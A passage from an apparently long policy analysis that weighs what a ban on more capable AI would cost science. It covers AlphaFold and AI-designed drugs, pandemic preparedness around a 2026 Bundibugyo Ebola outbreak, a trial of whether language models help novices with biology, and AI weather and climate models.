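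These are relative increases, so they could reflect biologists changing which proteins they study as well as doing more research. Such a change may still be valuable. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that AI helps individual scientists publish more but narrows the range of topics studied across science. AlphaFold, by contrast, seems to have broadened that range, perhaps because it provided information about neglected proteins.

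Drug research has changed more slowly. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in published tests of whether potential drugs bind to the previously unsolved proteins. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. But companies can't learn from a protein's structure alone which disease it affects, and biologists may need years to find out. If a Nobel Prize-winning model had no visible effect on this early stage of drug research within three years, a ban on its successors would probably take a long time to affect patients.

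### Antibiotics and drugs designed with AI

University researchers have used generative AI to design possible antibiotics. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) looked for compounds that kill the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea or *Staphylococcus aureus*, which causes skin and blood infections. Their software used two approaches: screening chemical fragments and building larger molecules around the promising ones, and designing molecules without a required fragment. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the work involved more than 45 million fragments and 36 million candidate molecules.

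The team synthesised 24 compounds, and seven killed bacteria selectively. According to EMJ's *AI Designs New Antibiotics to Tackle Drug-Resistant Bacteria*, the best compound against gonorrhoea reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice, and the best one against drug-resistant *S. aureus* worked against skin infections in mice. Seven out of 24 is an impressive rate for new antibiotics, but neither of these two compounds has reached human trials. AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) describes the next step as more chemistry and preclinical work.

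As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, whose application the FDA has accepted and should decide on in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda (2026) reported that in the two main phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo and 30 to 32% on an older pill, apremilast.

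How much AI contributed to this success is debatable. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. The drug's approval would therefore be weak evidence of how much a ban on new AI models would hold back drug research, though the chip rules could also slow large physics simulations.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a clearer example but further from approval. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico's software searched patient data, scientific papers and trial reports for proteins that might drive the disease, then narrowed them to those a small molecule could block. This led the company to a protein called TNIK, and a generative model then designed molecules to block it.

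In a phase 2a trial in China, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The difference of about 119 millilitres is large enough to matter to patients. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

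A phase 3 trial should give a firmer answer. The plan is to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 centres in China, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. If all goes well, the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

### How much time AI saves in a ten-year project

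Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK as a target to naming a drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The industry usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Novartis says it has cut its average from three years to between 18 months and two years, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Novo Nordisk says it used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, each lasting eight weeks, and now needs three rounds of four weeks, which would reduce the total from about 64 weeks to 12. These are all companies' own figures, and nobody has checked them independently.

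Discovery is only one part of drug development. The example below assumes a drug that once took ten years to develop, the short end of the industry's usual range of 10 to 15. Today's AI halves the discovery stage, and a ban keeps it at that length. Without a ban, better AI reduces discovery to six months. The other stages stay the same.

| Stage | Without AI | Today's AI, frozen by a ban | Better AI, no ban |
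|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1 trial | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Phase 2 trial | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase 3 trial | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| **Total** | **10 years** | **8.5 years** | **7.5 years** |

In this example, the ban delays each new drug by a year. Even if AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years. A company also has to learn to manufacture the drug reliably, and a better model for designing molecules helps little with building a factory. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile a list of AI drugs in trials, told CNA that he didn't expect regulators to approve them faster.

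The example could understate the loss because it holds the failure rate constant. Nearly nine in ten drugs fail in clinical trials, so choosing better candidates might help patients more than finding them sooner. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If this difference were real and success rates in other phases didn't change, the same number of phase 2 trials would produce 55% more approved drugs. The evidence is limited, and these companies may have chosen easier diseases or better-understood proteins.

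AI might also shorten trials. Sanofi told CNA that AI saved at least a year on an asthma drug by letting the company skip a dose-finding study. Amodei believes AI can substantially speed up both experiments and trials. Aliza Apple, who runs a programme at Eli Lilly that shares AI models with smaller companies, thinks the claim that AI can cure all disease overstates what it can do now.

Scarce data would limit progress with or without a ban. Matt Truppo, who leads AI strategy for Sanofi's research, said a model without the right training data "breaks down very quickly". Much of the best data belongs to drug companies, and Sanofi and Novo Nordisk say they don't give theirs to the leading AI companies for training. Under the draft agreement, both drugmakers could keep using their data to train narrow models, within the agreement's limits on computation.

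Drug companies also use general-purpose models. Novo Nordisk, for example, uses Anthropic's models in its research. Under a ban, it could keep using the current versions but would not get better ones. That loss would be an intended effect of the ban, not a side effect.

### Old models, new data and missing methods

Frozen models would remain useful in biology for a long time. Human proteins will have nearly the same shapes in a century as they have now, so AlphaFold's predictions will not become outdated the way a coding assistant's knowledge does. Biologists could also enter the sequences of newly discovered proteins into an old model. The main exception is that Miotti's proposed treaty would require them to give up the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2.

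Some fields would suffer more than others if they could not retrain models on new data. Antibiotic predictors need new measurements as bacteria evolve resistance, but these models can be very small. The model that found the antibiotic halicin in 2020 learned from tests of only 2,335 compounds, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*. A laboratory could easily retrain such a model without permission. The draft agreement's limits would mainly affect the largest protein and DNA models.

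New protein structures accumulate slowly, so delays in retraining would do less harm at first. If biologists kept solving structures at their average pace since the 1970s, the number of known structures would double in about five decades. A model frozen today would then have learned from only half of them. The harm would also depend on which proteins biologists had added, since a model can learn more from a few unusual structures than from thousands of familiar ones.

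Missing out on new methods could be a much greater loss. DeepMind's first AlphaFold beat its competitors in 2018 but was not accurate enough to replace experiments. AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy two years later. The archive of known protein structures had not changed much between the two, so most of the gain came from a better method. If governments had frozen AI methods in 2018, biologists might have retrained the first version many times without matching the second.

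Antibiotic research has also advanced through a series of AI methods. Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom* describes how James Collins's team at MIT used a model to find halicin in 2020, an improved model to find a new class of antibiotics in 2023, and generative models to design new compounds in 2025. The generative models included variational autoencoders, but *Accelerating antibiotic discovery through artificial intelligence*, a 2021 review, had already discussed using these to design antibiotics. Biologists often take years to apply an existing AI method, so they could keep making progress after a ban with methods that computer scientists had already published. The draft agreement's exemption for drug discovery research would help them do so.

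No study has measured how these losses would change over time, but the evidence suggests a rough order:

- **After 5 years:** Frozen models would still do most of what biologists need. Delays in retraining the largest models would probably be the biggest loss. Patients would notice very little, because almost every drug approved by then would already have been in development when the ban began.
- **After 20 years:** Missing methods would probably have become the biggest loss. Biologists would have tried many of the older ideas, and drugs from projects that began under the ban would be reaching patients.
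- **After 100 years:** Missing methods would almost certainly matter most, unless better microscopes, cheaper experiments or other tools had made AI less important to biology.

A ban's effect on new drugs could take years to appear and then grow. Suppose that each drug project takes ten years, and that missing methods reduce the number of successful projects by a further 0.5% with each year of the ban, compared with a world without one. The number of drugs approved each year would be unaffected five years into the ban, about 5% lower after 20 years, and 36% lower after a century. If the yearly reduction were 0.1% instead, approvals would be about 9% lower after a century. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because the best evidence on AI in biology covers only a few years.

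## Preparing for pandemics

A ban on more capable AI might deny vaccine makers tools that would have helped them respond faster to a pandemic, but it would also deny help to people who want to build biological weapons.

### How often severe pandemics occur

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the natural risk from records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population, and found that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as intensity rises. They combined this pattern with the yearly number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019 to estimate the present risk.

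If the annual probability p stays constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in n years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows this formula applied to the researchers' estimates. The last column shows the results if new diseases emerge three times as often, which they consider possible in the coming decades because of environmental change.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval | Chance per year | Chance per century | Chance per century if emergence triples |
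|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 59 years | 1.7% | 82% | Over 99% |
| COVID-19 without lockdowns and similar measures | 209 years | 0.5% | 38% | 76% |
| The 1918 influenza | 400 years | 0.25% | 22% | 55% |

The middle row assumes that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people if governments had done nothing. The first row uses official death counts, which missed many deaths, so a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 really was should be somewhat rarer than once in 59 years. Marani and colleagues also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so their figures describe how bad outbreaks get without modern medicine. Even so, at least one pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is likely during a ban that lasts a century.

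### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccines, wants the world to be able to make a new vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Modellers estimate that making vaccines this quickly would have saved more than 8 million lives during COVID-19, according to CEPI's strategy announcement in allAfrica's *Nigeria*. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

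CEPI (2026) called the mission achievable in the "not-too-distant future" and expects AI to help. *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, by its AI lead, Wahome, describes plans for a platform to speed up vaccine design. But CEPI's strategy director, Lucera (2026), points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100 days begin only once someone has detected and characterised the threat.

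Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, tested the mission in 2026 when it spread through the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| January or February | The first people probably caught the virus |
| 30 April | A laboratory tested the first samples and wrongly found no Ebola |
| 15 May (day 0) | Congo declared an outbreak |
| About two weeks later | CEPI had funded three vaccine projects |
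| 80 days after the first reported case | The first volunteers received experimental vaccines in safety trials |
| 25 August | 100 days after the international emergency declaration, no vaccine had approval |
| 26 October (day 164) | A trial began to test whether an existing Ebola vaccine protects against Bundibugyo |
| 30 November (day 199) | The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined that trial |

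By 30 November, Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 Bundibugyo cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, count the early response as a success. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, volunteers waited more than twice as long for the first experimental doses. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, add that faster vaccine design is not enough if factories, trials and regulators are not ready.

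### Detecting an outbreak

In Congo, the first long delay was in identifying the virus. Officials began to suspect Ebola in mid-April and tested samples on GeneXpert, the automated machine that the country's Ebola surveillance depends on. The machine could not detect Bundibugyo, the virus causing the outbreak, and officials eventually sent samples hundreds of miles to Kinshasa, where a more specialised test found it, according to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). The virus had probably been spreading for months by then. ERR's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid* describes a genetic study that dates the first infections to January or February, though the researchers had only 21 usable genomes.

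A month's delay is harmful when cases are growing quickly. Laboratories had confirmed 695 cases in Congo and Uganda by 11 June and 4,450 in Congo alone by 11 August. Part of this rise came from better testing. But if infections grew at the same rate as confirmed cases, they doubled about every 23 days, and a month's delay would let an outbreak grow to about 2.5 times its size.

Machine learning can help officials rank threats and forecast where an outbreak will spread. CEPI's *Disease X* describes VISTA, a CEPI-supported tool meant to identify and rank emerging viruses in near real time. CEPI is also spending $3.9 million on three projects that will turn case reports, genomes and population movement data into forecasts for the Bundibugyo response, according to its *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). But forecasts depend on patient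 data, and doctors in Congo mistook early cases for malaria and typhoid. There is little measured evidence that AI helps authorities recognise outbreaks sooner.

Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, argues that scientists had known about Bundibugyo for nearly two decades and already had the tools to diagnose it, but that nobody had built the system to use them quickly. A ban on advanced AI would not have changed this.

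### Predicting variants

Vaccine makers would like to know which mutations will help a virus evade the immune system before those mutations spread. Laboratories can test thousands of mutations against human antibodies, but only after enough people have been infected or vaccinated to supply the antibodies.

In *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023) built EVEscape, a model that uses data available before a pandemic to forecast which mutations will help a virus evade antibodies. It multiplies three estimates for each mutation: the chance that the virus still functions with it, the chance that it lies where antibodies can reach, and the chance that it stops them from binding. The first estimate comes from a variational autoencoder trained on related viral proteins, the second from the protein's shape, and the third from chemical differences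 between amino acids.

The researchers trained EVEscape on coronavirus sequences from before January 2020 and compared its predictions with the mutations that later appeared in the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. By May 2023, 50% of its top predictions had appeared, compared with 46% for laboratory tests that used antibodies collected up to 17 months into the pandemic and 24% for an earlier computer model. *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* counts only mutations found in more than 1,000 viral strains. By this stricter measure, 33% of EVEscape's pre-pandemic predictions came true, as did 15% of those from the early laboratory tests.

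These results are impressive for a model trained without data on the virus, but a vaccine maker could not have relied on them alone. Only 3% of the top predicted mutations had appeared by December 2020, and EVEscape could not predict which would appear first. The developers also ran the test after it was known which mutations had spread.

The forecasts could be more useful for choosing antibody drugs. Bamlanivimab, a COVID-19 treatment, lost its US authorisation because Omicron's mutations stopped it from binding. EVEscape ranks two mutations that can block its binding in the top 1% of its predictions for the whole spike protein, so a company with the forecast might have chosen an antibody that binds elsewhere.

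A ban would probably do little harm to this work. EVEscape's main component learns from one family of proteins at a time and is far smaller than the largest protein models, so researchers could almost certainly retrain it without reaching the Monitored Threshold. As in drug research, the main loss would be new methods.

### Designing a vaccine

With modern vaccine technology, designing a vaccine against a new virus from a familiar family can take days. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the genome. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that the two Bundibugyo candidates selected for the efficacy trial use the same technologies as the Oxford and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, but carry genetic instructions for a Bundibugyo surface protein instead of the coronavirus one. If better AI had saved two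 weeks on the design, Oxford's vaccine would have entered the efficacy trial on day 185 instead of day 199. Two weeks is a generous guess, since CEPI had awarded contracts within about that time.

AI could help much more by designing vaccines before an outbreak begins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have run a human trial of a vaccine whose key component was designed entirely by AI, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). They hope it will protect against all known human coronavirus variants and related bat viruses that might one day infect people. Jonathan Heeney, whose company DIOSynVax develops such vaccines, told Gavi that his team's software compares large numbers of viral sequences and designs new proteins that combine their shared features. The team then makes perhaps 10 to 20 of the best designs and tests them in the laboratory (Gavi's *Could AI help us develop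 vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*).

A broad vaccine that people had already received could prevent a pandemic instead of shortening it. But Heeney has a commercial interest in this approach, and an early human trial cannot show whether a vaccine works against a virus that has not yet emerged. If larger biology models proved much better at designing broad vaccines, losing them could be the greatest harm a ban does to pandemic preparedness.

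### Testing, manufacturing and distribution

Before approving a vaccine, regulators need to see whether it protects people exposed to the virus. In Congo, researchers use ring vaccination, offering a vaccine to people who have been in contact with a confirmed case.

In a simplified trial, half of 4,000 contacts of Ebola patients receive a vaccine. If 2% of the unvaccinated contacts fall ill and the vaccine prevents 80% of cases, researchers would expect about 40 cases in the unvaccinated group and 8 in the vaccinated group. With only 400 contacts, they would expect about 4 and 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better software for designing vaccines does not reduce the number of contacts a trial needs or shorten the wait for symptoms, which can take three weeks to appear.

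AI can still save time in preparing a trial. In late 2025, CEPI and PATH, a global health organisation, began assessing whether existing AI products could help teams write trial protocols faster (Wairimu (2026), in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*). Better forecasts could also help researchers place trials where people are about to be exposed, though health workers in Congo keep finding new cases among people nobody was monitoring.

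Manufacturing was fast in Congo's case. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford's vaccine, and by the end of November it had made about 620,000 doses, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. A global pandemic would require billions. CEPI wants access to regional factories that can make 1 to 2 billion doses, enough to give one dose to between an eighth and a quarter of humanity. It also hopes to use AI in these factories, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*. AI might raise their output, but the factories still have to be built.

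Distribution depends even less on AI. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes violence against health workers in eastern Congo and aid workers' concern that people there will not be able to afford an approved vaccine. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, fears distrust of vaccines could reduce uptake in a future pandemic. He spoke after the United States cut all its funding for Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines.

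A critic of the ban could reply that these are the limits of present AI. A far more capable system might predict a vaccine's effects well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials, or run laboratories and factories more efficiently than people can. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (2026) believes AI could significantly speed up the development of tests, treatments and vaccines. A ban would deliberately give up most of the gains from a system this general.

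### AI and biological weapons

The same secretariat warns that AI could help people create new biological threats, accidentally or deliberately. Hatchett also lists engineered threats that AI might make possible among the dangers CEPI is preparing for.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this danger, a randomised trial. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

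Only 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The models often gave participants wrong technical details, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The trial is weak evidence that AI provides no help, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. More importantly, the trial took place between June and August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. It also included no experienced biologists, who might get more out of a model and notice its mistakes.

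AI companies are more cautious than this trial alone would suggest. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added stronger biological safeguards to some models, because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. They have kept such safeguards on their strongest models in 2026.

A ban would slow the growth of the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks but would not remove it. People would keep the models they have already downloaded, and better methods could make small models more dangerous. Exemptions for biology could also preserve some of the danger, since a model that predicts which mutations evade immunity might help an attacker as well as a vaccine maker. Governments can reduce the risk without restricting AI, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and by tightening rules on pathogen research.

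### Whether a ban would make pandemics more dangerous

Let N be the expected yearly deaths from natural pandemics, and W those from deliberate ones if AI stops improving. Suppose better AI multiplies the number of deliberate pandemics by m but prevents a share d of the deaths in every pandemic. It then saves lives overall if (1 − d) × (N + mW) is less than N + W, which means:

d > (m − 1)W ÷ (N + mW)

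The table gives the share of deaths that better AI would have to prevent just to break even.

| Better AI multiplies deliberate pandemics by | If W is a tenth of N | If W equals N |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4% | 17% |
| 2 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 45% | 82% |

Nobody knows W or m. The first row uses the trial's estimate of 1.4, which is for a single laboratory task, and an attack would require many other steps to succeed. The table still shows that small improvements in vaccines could outweigh a small increase in the risk of attack, but not a tenfold increase.

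AI as of mid-2025 seems to add little to either the danger of pandemics or the protection against them, and the evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. As models improve, the danger could grow sooner than the protection. An attacker can use better advice immediately, whereas a vaccine maker with a better design still needs trials, factories and people willing to be vaccinated. A ban would therefore probably make the world slightly safer from pandemics in its first decade or two. Over a century, it could make the world less safe if continued AI progress would have produced vaccines against whole families of viruses.

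The practical difficulties of laboratory work also slow attackers, so this conclusion is weaker for novices than for skilled groups that already have a laboratory and mainly lack knowledge.

### Measures that do not need better AI

Some of the most promising defences against pandemics would remain available under any ban. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can remove or inactivate airborne viruses in schools, hospitals and offices. Stockpiles of reusable respirators could protect nurses and delivery drivers from the first day of an outbreak, months before a vaccine exists. Because these measures don't target a specific virus, they would also work against many engineered viruses that nobody had predicted.

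Sewage monitoring could give earlier warning, because infected people often shed a virus before they see a doctor, and many never see one. Laboratories can look for known viruses in a sample or read all the genetic material in it. Reading all the genetic material needs a fair amount of computing, but much less than training a large AI model.

None of these measures would suit every outbreak. Cleaner air would do little against Bundibugyo, which spreads through contact with bodily fluids. In SciTechDaily's *A Deadly Ebola-Like Virus Is Spreading. Are We Ready?* (2026), the virologist Nancy Sullivan explains that health workers have to find and isolate patients, trace their contacts and protect themselves from infection. Sewage monitoring works poorly where few homes have sewers, as in much of eastern Congo. Officials there would gain more from tests that can detect a whole family of viruses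 and from regional laboratories that can sequence a sample without sending it to the capital, both of which Nuzzo recommends.

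## Weather forecasting, climate modelling and clean energy

Meteorologists can compare a new weather model with the actual weather every day, whereas a new vaccine needs months of trials. Weather forecasting is therefore one of the few sciences in which people can measure fairly precisely what AI has added.

### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics model on a grid with points 9 km apart. Models use approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as the growth of a single cloud, and these formulas cause many of the errors in forecasts.

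A learned model has no such equations. Its developers train it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Meteorologists make a reanalysis by running a physics model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with old measurements from satellites, ships, aircraft and weather stations. During training, the learned model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict the state six hours later. To make a forecast, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

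ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has a single-forecast version and an ensemble version that produces many possible forecasts. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that the ensemble version was trained on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017 and on eight years of more recent data. This version has 229 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model.

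AIFS still depends on a physics model and a supercomputer to produce its initial conditions. According to ECMWF (2025), both models start from the same conditions, which combine an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations. In November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* described a real-time trial of a system that forecasts directly from observations, but ECMWF's main services do not yet work this way.

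### The operational record

ECMWF began using AIFS for daily forecasts in February 2025 and added the ensemble version a few months later. For most variables, AIFS makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than the physics model's, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Its rain forecasts can extend up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It is much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but tends to underestimate their strength.

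AIFS's coarser grid, with points about 31 km apart, probably explains some of its failures. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Both of ECMWF's ensembles underestimated the heaviest rain, AIFS by more than the physics ensemble. Two weeks later, AIFS did better than the physics ensemble on a heatwave in France.

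The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own AI models in December 2025. One 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics model needs, according to TechSpot. An AI ensemble of 31 forecasts uses 9% of the computing of its physics counterpart and remains useful for 18 to 24 hours longer (ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026)). Combining the AI and physics ensembles gave the best results, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). This suggests that the two ensembles make different mistakes.

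The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that three-day hurricane forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists still decide which ones to trust.

Physics-based forecasts had improved by roughly one day per decade since the 1980s, so the one-day gain from AI, made in a few years, equalled about a decade of earlier progress.

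AI forecasting saves energy, but the savings are easy to exaggerate. ECMWF says making a forecast with AIFS takes about a thousandth of the energy that the physics model uses, but this leaves out training and preparing the initial conditions. Training takes little energy. The run described earlier, with 64 A100 chips for a week, would use about 4,300 kilowatt-hours at 400 watts per chip, roughly a European household's annual electricity use. Preparing the initial conditions matters more because forecasters have to do it several times a day.

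### Record-breaking extremes

Warnings save the most lives in weather that people have never experienced, which a model trained on past weather might be worst at predicting. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

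Most of the AI models tested were more accurate than ECMWF's physics model in ordinary weather, but the physics model was more accurate for record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this weakness comes from training those models to make a single forecast that minimises the average squared error. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35°C. If the record is 38°C, the model would not predict a new one, even though there is a 50% chance of it.

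Newer models produce an ensemble instead. Developers train some of them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here E means the average, X and X′ are two randomly chosen forecasts from the ensemble, and y is the observed value. The first term penalises distance from the observed value, and the second rewards spread among the forecasts, which represents uncertainty. Lower scores are better. If the temperature in the example reaches 40°C, a single forecast of 35°C scores 5, and an ensemble split evenly between 30°C and 40°C scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

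Wessel and colleagues compared two ensemble models from Google, GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble in forecasting heat over land in 2022. On a standard score for probability forecasts, GenCast was 21% better than the physics ensemble at predicting three days ahead whether heat records would occur, and WeatherNext 2 was 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

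The advantage was smaller when the forecasts were compared with thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, every forecast in the AI ensembles was too low for 50 to 52% of records, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed. They tested only one year and one variable, so Zhang and colleagues' results for cold and wind still stand, and neither team tested extreme rain. But for heat, researchers seem to have overcome much of the weakness within a few years by changing the training method.

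### What a ban would do to forecasts

A frozen AI weather model would become less accurate whenever meteorologists improved the physics system that supplies its initial conditions. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when ECMWF prepared an upgrade to its physics system for May 2026, the new initial conditions made the old version of its AI model, AIFS, produce errors in temperature near the ground that were up to 20% larger. Retraining on a few months of data from the new system largely fixed the problem. An earlier upgrade changed the soil moisture data and contributed to what ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox", blobs of false rain far from any real weather system.

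Under the draft agreement, ECMWF could at first retrain its AI forecasting model, AIFS, freely. If tighter limits later required approval for each retraining, delays in granting it could leave the centre with worse forecasts for months.

Like biologists, weather researchers would have fewer new methods to borrow from general AI, which supplied the transformers in AIFS and the diffusion technique in GenCast. But they could probably keep making progress with ideas of their own. Statisticians and meteorologists used the CRPS to judge forecasts long before anyone trained AI with it, and in ECMWF's tests, a CRPS-trained model was more accurate than a diffusion model.

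Weather services would also lose help from AI companies. NOAA built its main AI model by fine-tuning one from Google DeepMind (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, uses live satellite data to make hourly forecasts on a 5 km grid (Engadget, *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts*). Google says the model predicts rain and snow up to 50% more accurately. Companies might invest less in such models if a ban shrank the rest of their AI business, though ECMWF has shown that a public agency can build a good one.

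Shutting down the supercomputers that prepare the initial conditions would harm forecasts most, because neither kind of model could then run normally.

### Simulating a warmer climate

Climate scientists simulate decades or centuries of weather to learn how its averages and extremes change as greenhouse gases build up. Machine learning models can run these simulations with much less computing power.

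NeuralGCM, which Google published in 2024, uses physical equations for large movements of air and a neural network for clouds, radiation and other processes that a coarse grid cannot represent. Google said the model could simulate a year in eight minutes on one AI chip, while X-SHiELD, a detailed American physics model, would need 20 days on about 13,000 processors. The comparison overstates NeuralGCM's advantage because that version's grid points are about 140 km apart, compared with about 3 km for X-SHiELD.

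ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, goes further by replacing all the atmospheric physics with a neural network. Scientists call such a model an emulator. ACE2 can simulate about 1,500 years of weather in a day. This speed is most useful for studying rare events, because estimating the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave requires thousands of simulated years.

Both models have trouble with climates unlike the past. The world warmed by only about 0.7°C between 1979 and 2017, so the training data contain no examples of a much hotter planet. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature also rose together during those years, which makes it hard for a model to learn their separate effects. ACE2 did not respond entirely realistically when its developers changed one without the other. NeuralGCM behaved plausibly when its developers warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2°C, but not by 4°C.

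Scientists can get around this by training emulators on physics simulations of warmer worlds. Researchers trained one version of ACE2 on simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, and it reproduced the climate at tripled carbon dioxide well. But when they suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the emulator's atmosphere warmed too quickly and violated the conservation of energy. An emulator trained this way also copies the physics model's mistakes, so scientists cannot use it to settle how clouds will change in a warmer world, which is one of the main uncertainties in climate science.

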